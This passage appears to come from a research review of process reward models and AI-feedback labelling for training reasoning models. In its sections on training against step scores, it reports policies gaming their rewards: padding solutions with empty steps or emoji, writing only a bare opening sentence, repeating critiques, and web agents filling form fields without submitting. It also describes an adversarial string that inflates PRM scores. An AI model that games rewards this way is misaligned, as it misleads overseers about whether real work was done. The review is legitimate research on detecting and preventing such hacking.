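The same small-scale setup produced the estimate that active learning, or choosing the most useful solutions to label, makes labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The team then built a training set in which 80% of the solutions had high scores but wrong answers, since each of these must contain a mistake that the small model had missed. The experiment used no human labellers, and the estimate comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines. The result for the largest dataset fell somewhat below its fitted line, and an attempt to retrain the small model during the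 process was unstable.

The biggest limit is that the team did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. It tested only whether a PRM picks good solutions from a fixed set. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presents it as a way to train models directly to reason in ways people would approve of, but this was a prediction, not a result. The announcement does say it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

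The test also graded only final answers, so 78.2% does not measure how often the PRM would reject B. The team published some mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice puts a random ball into Bob's bag, which holds one ball of each of five colours, and Bob then puts a random ball into hers. The PRM accepted a step that counted five ways for the bags to end up as they began. There are ten, because whichever ball Alice moves, Bob then has two balls of that colour to choose from.

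### The price of a step label

PRM800K contains about 11 human labels per solution, whereas an ORM needs one automatic comparison with a stored answer. The dataset took more labelling per solution than that figure suggests, because the team collected 1.09 million labels and set aside about a quarter of them. The team had used some of these to test the labellers, and others came from tasks that a labeller could not complete.

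Labeling the steps of harder problems requires annotators with rarer expertise. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions with the first mistake, if any, marked. Its problems range from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The team hired experts with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The first three agreed on 95.9% of sound solutions to GSM8K problems, but on 47.8% of flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed. At that rate, with at least three readings per solution, producing 3,400 usable cases takes more than 14,000 expert readings.

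Step labels for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics, took more than 500 hours of human work, including three rounds of review. Labels for *OSReward* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate computers, took roughly 800 hours, even though annotators gave only one verdict per run. Marking every action would presumably have taken much longer.

In some domains it is unclear what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a step and lists several ways to divide a model's reasoning, including by sentence, by line break and by asking a model to do it. Line breaks are a poor guide even in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that line breaks split some solutions into fragments and left others in long blocks, so the team had a language model divide every solution again. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025),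 the problem is worst in areas such as programming, where distant parts of an answer depend on one another.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that step-level scores didn't help at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. The researchers tried splitting the reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags. They scored the pieces with an AI judge, with rules that matched intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. Where they found a plausible signal, it differed too much between linear algebra and logic to be useful as a general method.

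These costs explain the interest in labels that need no people. For a solution with ten steps, the options compare like this:

| Source of the label | Work for a ten-step solution | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check (for an ORM) | 1 comparison | Whether the final answer matches |
| People | Up to 10 expert judgments | Whether a person accepts the step |
| Monte Carlo | 80 completions by a model | Whether a model can still reach the answer |
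| AI judge | 1 reading by a model | Whether a model finds fault with the step |
| Repeated AI judge | 16 readings by a model | Whether most readings accept the step |

### Monte Carlo labels and the return of solution B

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by random sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used one to label steps. They cut a solution off after step i, had a language model finish it N times, and compared the final answers with the stored one. This gives two possible labels:

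$$y_i^{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number of correct continuations}}{N},\qquad y_i^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With N = 8, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. Paying people to label that many would have been far beyond most teams' budgets.

A step's label depends on whether the step can lead to the correct answer, not on whether the step itself is correct. A model continuing from B's "20 ÷ 4 = 5" may well ignore the 5, work out the cost of the pens, and get the correct answer, 8. If one of eight continuations does this, the step gets a hard label of 1. The problem is worse at B's last step, because the solution is already complete and its answer is correct, so the step's label is just the outcome label. B's two steps are therefore both labelled 1, the same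 as A's.

The opposite error appears on hard problems. If a model reaches the right answer from a sound step only one time in ten, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the sound step gets a 0. Extra continuations reduce this error but make wrong steps more likely to pass. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in 20, that step passes 19% of the time with 4 continuations, 34% with 8 and 81% with 32. Math-Shepherd reports signs of this in 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. Its hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives.

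Math-Shepherd used its PRM to pick the best of 256 solutions, and this gave more correct final answers than using an ORM or a majority vote. On MATH, its PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. Math-Shepherd had four times as much training data, and that data came from models like the ones it was scoring, whereas PRM800K consists of solutions by GPT-4.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) tested this more closely in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources, then measured how often each PRM picked a correct answer from eight solutions and how well it found mistakes in ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it passes a sound one, so a PRM that passes every solution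 scores zero.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, all of ProcessBench | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. The three PRMs scored close together in best-of-8, and a plain majority vote beat them all with 66.2%. They differed widely at finding mistakes, where the PRM trained on human labels did best with less than a third of the data. Monte Carlo labels worked best on school arithmetic, where a model can usually reach the right answer from a correct step, and much worse on olympiad problems.

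Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions like B. Best-of-N scores a PRM only on whether the solution it picks has the right answer, so a PRM can score lower for correctly rejecting B. In ProcessBench, trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the three. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the rates for current models may be quite different, but trace error rose with difficulty for every model that Zheng and colleagues tested.

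These cases also directly test whether a PRM catches B. Among solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the mistake in 9.6% of the MATH cases and 1.2% of the Omni-MATH cases. The same base model trained on PRM800K located it in 50.0% and 28.2%. Training on Math-Shepherd's automatically generated labels therefore loses most of the expected benefit of step-level scoring, and even with PRM800K's human labels, the model misses half or more of these mistakes.

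Some PRMs had shifted back towards scoring outcomes. Four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest step score to the last step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the practice of tuning PRMs for best-of-N.

Monte Carlo scores also have to be combined differently. If a solution to a hard problem has five steps, each scored at a 50% chance of eventual success, the product is about 0.03 even though every step is sound. The last score already takes the whole solution into account, and Zhang and colleagues found that it worked better than the product or the minimum for these PRMs. For PRMs trained on labels from people or an AI judge, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score. Researchers use "PRM" for both kinds of model, so readers have to check which quantity a given PRM predicts.

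Monte Carlo labels are still useful for checking an AI judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods placed the first mistake at the same step. This kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on data filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 from PRM800K, so human labels don't set the upper limit on performance, at least for a fixed set of 264,000 samples. The released PRM located the mistake in 68.1% of the B-like cases from MATH and 56.0% of those from Omni-MATH.

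### AI-judged steps

An AI judge reads the solution and marks each step, without needing a stored answer or continuations. Each label records whether the step looks wrong to the judge, so the judge's mistakes become errors in the labels.

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the PRM trained on an AI judge's labels passed about 95% or more of the error-free solutions at every level of difficulty, but found the first mistake in only 44% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 22% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

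Another judge erred in the other direction, by marking correct steps as wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) tested a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model on 1,152 steps from PRM800K. The model agreed with the human labels on 78.6% of them. Only 11.2% of the steps contained mistakes, so a judge that passed every step would have agreed on 88.8%. The model made about 247 errors, and it could have missed at most 129 bad steps, so at least 117 of the errors were false alarms.

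Errors also add up across steps. The solutions averaged 7.7 steps, so if the judge's errors were independent, it would mark every step correctly in only about 16% of solutions. Ye and colleagues tried to detect unreliable verdicts by having the judge write ten critiques of each step and measuring how much they disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.68 at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, which is some help but not enough to clean a dataset.

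### More checks in place of answers

Repeating the check can also improve the label. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. A majority vote decided each step's label. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on written checks that matched the vote.

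This PRM reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 63.9 for one trained on single checks. It also beat a PRM whose labels came from a checker that had seen the correct answer (66.4). Rahman and colleagues think seeing the answer biased that checker. It tended to pass bad steps if the solution ended correctly and fail good steps if it didn't, which is how an outcome label treats B and C. The margin is only 1.1 points, so it is safer to conclude only that seeing the answer didn't help. OpenAI's human labellers also saw the final answers, which may have biased some of their labels in the same way.

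The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote of 16 checks matched their labels on 89% of the steps, while a single check matched on 76%. If each check were right 76% of the time and their errors were independent, the vote would be right about 99% of the time. Human error may explain some of the gap between 89% and 99%, but most of it probably comes from mistakes that the checks share. Voting cannot remove shared mistakes, so a policy could still learn to exploit them. Some policies that Rahman and colleagues trained did learn to game step-based rewards.

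The paper tests the method only on mathematics. Because the method needs no stored answers, it would in principle work on problems that have none. The labels there would be only as good as the judge, and there would be no answer key to catch the judge's mistakes.

Better judges should make better labels, and the judges used for these datasets were ordinary language models from 2024 and 2025. In the original ProcessBench tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, already scored 87.9 as a critic, above every PRM mentioned here. But careful annotation may still be needed. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared PRMs on ProcessBench again. The Alibaba team's PRM, which had the most step-level training data, still had the best overall score, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are inferred without annotators,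 scored very low.

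## What happens when a model is trained against step-level scores?

A PRM that ranks finished solutions well can still be a poor training reward. Best-of-N uses the PRM to select from solutions the policy already generates, few of which exploit the PRM's errors. Training against the PRM changes the policy so that steps the PRM overrates become more common, and much of the output may eventually be unlike anything in the PRM's training data. A PRM also offers more to exploit than an ORM does, because it gives a reward at every step and the number of steps depends on what the policy writes.

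### Paying by the step

Reinforcement learning usually adds up an agent's rewards. Suppose a PRM gives every correct step a score of 1. Solution A to the pen problem has two correct steps, 4 × 3 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8, so its total reward is 2. Adding the useless steps "12 is an even number" and "8 is less than 20" raises the total to 4. If the reward were the lowest step score instead, both versions would get 1, so the padding would not increase the reward.

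In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a policy learned to pad its solutions with extra steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics and received 5 points for a correct answer plus the sum of its step scores, each at most 1, so six extra steps at 0.9 added more reward than a correct answer. Its solutions grew longer while their steps shrank to single words or emoji. The PRM gave some of these steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but any score above zero increased the total, and one solution collected 146 points. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the data, despite a KL penalty, while a policy rewarded only for correct answers reached 30.6%. Similarly, a model that learned to write critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) began repeating the same critique,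 which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two fixes. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from every step score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward. "Delta" rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next step's. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score however long the solution is. With both fixes, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one point above training on correct answers alone. The gain was small but fairly consistent, and was absent only once across six models and three measures of accuracy.

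### Scoring a solution by its worst step

DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts when it developed its R1 reasoning model. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed a mismatch: developers often choose between solutions by their lowest step score, but in training they add the scores up. The team's method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If a solution has step scores r₁ to rₙ and its worst step is w, the credit for step t is

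$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Under the usual rule, the credit for step t is the sum of the scores for step t and all later steps. The table compares the two rules for a PRM that scores each good step +1 and each bad step −1.

| Solution | Step scores | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (wrong subtraction) | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |
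| C with two empty steps first | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| D (adds pens to dollars) | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the opening steps of the padded version of C more likely, even though its answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in a real training example, where the sum rewarded three steps of planning and penalised the working that followed. The policy learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score avoids this, but it penalises C's correct multiplication as much as the mistake. PURE softens the minimum by giving every step some weight, with far more on low scores, but it still loses some of the precise credit assignment that makes PRMs attractive.

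The team trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 8,000 competition problems. When they used the sum, training collapsed by step 25. The minimum gave these average accuracies on five mathematics tests:

| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM plus some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
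| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM only, the paper gives an average of 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%.) The PRM alone did about as well as checking every answer and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. The mixed runs did best, scoring 2 to 5 points higher than the PRM alone, even though they had stored answers for only a tenth of the problems. The 5-point gain is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one 40-question test on which the mixed policy got nine more questions right.

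These figures come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they leave out later failures. At step 270 of a PRM-only run, the PRM's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to write irrelevant pleasantries or nothing at all. This PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't detect that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues consider such hacking inevitable when a PRM of this design is the only reward.

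*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) supports that view. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against each of three PRMs without stored answers, and accuracy collapsed within 40 steps every time. With one of them, the PURE team's PRM, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% and then fell to zero.

Adding answer checks to step scores doesn't always prevent collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that used both, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

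### High scores and almost no right answers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three PRMs: Skywork's 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, and the 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had done well on ProcessBench.

They first edited solutions and measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Alibaba 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
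| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the working | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored harmless rewording, but neither reliably penalised a solution to an unrelated question, and false assumptions barely changed the scores from Skywork's PRM. None of these edits raised the average score.

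Tiwari and colleagues searched for a 100-token string that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The string they found for the small Skywork PRM raised the average score of eight solutions that the search had not used from 0.31 to 0.92. For the larger Skywork PRM, the average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and for the Alibaba PRM it fell from 0.29 to 0.25. These smaller changes mean little with only eight solutions per test.

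The Alibaba PRM resisted the search but failed as a training reward. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Alibaba PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the policy wrote only a sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

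The Skywork run used the last step's score and the Alibaba run used the minimum, so summing step scores can't be the whole problem. Under the minimum rule, a policy can raise its reward by leaving out a doubtful step, but not by adding a step. A solution that makes no claims has nothing to mark down, so a bare opening sentence could earn as much as solution A. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that policies in several studies either padded their solutions or wrote extremely few steps.

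To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording cut it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on style. Accuracy was so low that little of the remaining gain can reflect correct solutions. The test was harsh because AIME problems are far too hard for a model of this size, and training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The PURE policies, which started out more capable, did improve before they began exploiting a loophole.

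These results show why a PRM's score on a test such as ProcessBench poorly predicts its value in training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a PRM by its effect on the policy trained with it.

### Agents and explanations

When the steps are actions, a policy can collect rewards for useful-looking activity without finishing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that keep filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Withholding all step rewards until the agent succeeds stops this, but it leaves an agent that always fails at first with no signal to learn from. In the video-editing experiments of *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), the model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. After update 30, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Phasing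 out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, but the final score on the first three task types was 0.568, barely above the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

Step scores have helped in other agent tasks. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that they produced better data-analysis agents than outcome rewards alone. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, training with PRM scores gave results of 36.6 and 36.8, compared with 34.7 for rule-based step rewards and 27.5 before training. PRO-CUA compares candidate actions one step at a time, so the agent probably gains little by taking more steps.

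Most of these studies can't measure the quality of the reasoning directly, so they detect hacking only when final results get worse. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where reasoning can be scored exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program worked out exactly which features of the request mattered. Training on this exact score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87 on rules the model had not seen. Another run used a flawed score that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The flawed score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. In one example from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three mattered.

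Process rewards can therefore work well when the scorer is accurate. Scorers that misjudged the level of quality but ranked explanations nearly correctly also did little harm. It is uncertain how much damage a flawed score does. In the original experiment, it left the model about 0.22 worse than the exact score did, but in ten runs on a second implementation the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10. Rewarding how reasoning looks can also make that reasoning a less faithful guide to what the model does, a risk supported by work on preference training and explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues cite.

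### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Padding has a precedent in older reinforcement learning. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recounts, an agent that got a bonus for reaching a useful place could profit by returning there repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by charging the agent for leaving. Each state s, which here means the question and the steps so far, gets a number Φ(s) called its potential. Moving from s to s′ earns the extra reward

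$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and a solution that goes from s₀ to s_N earns a total of Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) in extra reward. Every solution to a question starts from the same s₀. If the developer also sets the potential of every finished solution to zero, all solutions get the same total bonus and the best one stays best.

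Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of success, which is 0.5 for the pen question and 0.9 after "4 × 3 = 12". The reward for that step is 0.4. Adding "12 is an even number" leaves the potential at 0.9, so the reward for that step is 0. The potential drops to zero at the last step, so the reward there is −0.9, plus 1 if the answer is right. The total is 0.5 for any right answer and −0.5 for any wrong one, with or without padding.

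The potential must be zero at every end state. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent earns more by reaching the end state worth 0.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two extensions of this idea to training that combines a PRM with an answer check. One subtracts the solution's average step score from each of its step scores:

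$$F'_t=F_t-\bar F$$

The adjusted scores always add up to zero. If C's steps score 1 and 0, they become 0.5 and −0.5, so the good step still gets more credit than the bad one. Padded A's four perfect scores all become zero. The other method adjusts the step rewards by comparing them with the answer check, so that a wrong answer can never receive a higher total reward than a right one.

The team tested both methods on about 84,000 existing solutions with step labels. With the ordinary sum of step and answer rewards, about 30% of the solutions with the highest reward for their question had wrong answers. The Delta repair reduced this to about 21%. Delta keeps the first step's score in the total, which may explain why it didn't remove the problem. Both new methods reduced the figure to zero.

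This guarantee assumes no discounting, complete solutions and a reliable answer check. It identifies only the best policy, which training may not find. Forbes and colleagues report no training run. GRPO adds another complication because it rescales rewards within each group of answers. *TACO* (2026) uses potential-based shaping with GRPO and treats the theorem as an argument that the method is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole training process.

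Here too, "the best policy" means the best according to the answer check. B's answer is correct, so B earns the same total as A under both of Forbes and colleagues' methods. This keeps the PRM's errors from overriding the answer check, but it also gives up the PRM's main advantage, which was ranking A above B.

### Tying each step to the outcome

Conditional Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, introduced, changes what the PRM predicts. For each step, the model estimates h_t, the chance that the solution first goes wrong at that step, given that it was sound until then. The step's reward is the logarithm of the chance that it does not go wrong:

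$$r_t=\log(1-h_t),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)=\log S$$

S is the estimated chance that the final answer is right. It has the same form as the product that OpenAI used to rank solutions, so training and ranking now use the same quantity. No step reward can be above zero, so padding a solution with extra steps never raises its total. If A's steps have a 3% and a 4% chance of going wrong, its total is −0.07, and adding two empty steps with a 1% risk each lowers it to −0.09. C's bad subtraction, with a 96% risk, brings its total to −3.25.

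Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. But that potential is not zero at the end of a solution, so Grześ's condition doesn't hold. Without an answer check, the policy maximises the model's estimate of success, so a higher reward reflects real success only if that estimate is right. An empty answer could earn close to zero, the highest possible total, unless the model has learned that such answers fail. B also remains a problem, because the method defines a wrong step as one after which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, and B has no such steps.

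Conditional Reward Modeling did well in the team's own comparison, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Without answer checks, average accuracy was 36.9% with an ordinary PRM, 42.2% with PURE and 48.5% with Conditional Reward Modeling. Answer checks alone gave 43.7%, and adding them to Conditional Reward Modeling gave 49.7%. The ordinary PRM led to long, repetitive solutions as its scores rose, while Conditional Reward Modeling stayed stable during the runs shown. But individual results are noisy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, adding answer checks to Conditional Reward Modeling lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

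The method still needs labels that mark the first mistake in at least some solutions. Training the reward model without them lowered best-of-128 accuracy on MATH problems from 56.6% to 38.2%. Using a tenth of the labels raised it to 47.6%, and using half raised it to 55.0%.

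## Can AI preference labels replace human ones, and how reliable are they?

Every learned scorer needs labels, and RLAIF gives the labelling to a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as swapping one probability for another. The chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ gives way to the chance that a model does:

$$P_{\text{human}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\;\longrightarrow\;P_{\text{AI}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

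Switching from human to AI preference labels doesn't require changing the rest of the training. The switch is safe if AI and human labelers have similar probabilities of preferring one answer over another, including for unusual answers that training may later make common.

### From written principles to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced RLAIF at Anthropic. They wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They began with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and wrote 16 principles in ordinary English. One asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The training went as follows:

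1. The helpful model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt.
4. An AI judge read the prompt, both answers and one principle, and chose between the answers.
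5. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices.
6. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as the reward.

Steps 3 to 6 are RLAIF. The label in step 4 is the judge's probability for each option. If the judge gives the first answer 0.7, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the preference model scores that answer log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points above the other. These graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. Judges that reasoned before choosing nearly always gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points. Bai and colleagues therefore limited those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the gap to at most 0.41 points. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

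Constitutional AI still used many human labels. Its preference model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples for the AI judge and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Crowdworkers then compared the finished policies in conversation.

Bai and colleagues found the new policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. It was also almost never evasive. But the comparison was biased towards the AI labels, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that engage with a sensitive question over answers that dodge it. The people who produced the older human harmlessness labels had no such instruction and often rewarded dodging. The human-trained policy had therefore learned a standard the researchers no longer held,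 which explains part of its disadvantage.

The policy could hack the AI-labelled reward too. With too much training, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### Letting the judge score answers directly

As training changes the policy, its answers drift away from those that the preference model learned from, and the preference model goes stale. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried leaving it out. In their direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probability for each rating:

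$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the judge splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the score is 7.5. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

On a summarisation task where both methods used the same small judge, people preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time, or an estimated 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons: the direct scores don't become outdated as the policy changes, and no information is lost in training a second model to imitate the judge. Their experiment can't separate the two. Direct RLAIF also takes more compute per update, because the judge has to score every answer the policy generates in training. The judge can still have fixed weaknesses, and the policy is now directly exposed to them.

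### How AI labels compared with human ones in 2023

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels on the same tasks, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. The tasks were summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The largest of Google's PaLM 2 models supplied the AI labels, and the smallest was the policy. People then ranked the resulting answers. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length, where the paper gives them.

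| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| RLAIF with a small judge preferred to the starting model | 68% (59%) | not tested |
| Direct RLAIF with a small judge preferred to the starting model | 74% (65%) | 66% |

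For harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

An AI label cost about 6 cents at GPT-4's prices that year, including a second reading with the answers in reverse order, while a human label cost about 67 cents at the rates of Google's labelling service. These figures leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge, and are now mainly of historical interest.

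The AI-trained reward models were less accurate than the human-trained ones at predicting new human choices (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue), yet the policies trained with them performed about equally well. In another test, a reward model that was 77.9% accurate produced a worse policy than one that was 74.2% accurate. Accuracy on existing answers only weakly predicts how useful a preference model is for training, and the same is true of ProcessBench scores for PRMs.

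### Which problems with human labels this solves

AI labels are easiest to justify where human labels are scarce. A team can use a model to label hundreds of thousands of comparisons in the time it takes to recruit human annotators. DeepSeek, for example, trained a reward model for R1 on AI-labelled comparisons.

AI labelling also helps when nobody has written down the criteria, because the judge can be given a written principle. Bai and colleagues point out that no one can summarise what tens of thousands of human choices reward in total. A principle is short enough to read, and changing it doesn't require a new round of human labelling. In the pen problem, a judge told only to pick the correct answer has no basis for preferring A to B, since both end in 8. A principle such as "prefer a method that would still work at another price" provides that basis. The judge may still apply the principle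 badly, and its interpretation of a vague word such as "ethical" is as hidden as any annotator's.

Inconsistency is a harder problem. Unlike a group of annotators, a model can give the same verdict every time it gets the same prompt, but its verdicts can still conflict with each other. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people and models rated answers individually and also chose between them in pairs. For both, the ratings disagreed with the choices in 60% of comparisons.

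### Position, length and self-preference

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by showing AI judges each pair of summaries in both orders. The large judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the medium one for 21% and the small one for 56%. The large judge tended to favour the summary shown first, while the other two tended to favour the one shown second. These were 2023 models, and newer judges may differ.

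Averaging the two readings removes much of the problem. Suppose answer A deserves a score g points above B's, and the judge adds b points to whichever answer comes first. The averaged label is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(g+b)+\sigma(g-b)\big]$$

which is above 0.5 exactly when g is above zero. With g = 0.5 and b = 1, the two readings give 0.82 and 0.38. The second reading alone would favour the wrong answer, but the average is 0.60, close to the 0.62 that an unbiased judge would give. A policy can't exploit position bias anyway, because it doesn't control the order in which the judge sees the answers.

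Averaging a judge's preferences over both answer orders does not remove a bias toward length, because the longer answer keeps its bonus when the order changes. In Lee and colleagues' test, the trained policies wrote summaries of about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, and adjusting for length cut RLAIF's win rate from 71% to 59%. People also favor longer answers, so a judge that imitates human preferences well is likely to do the same.

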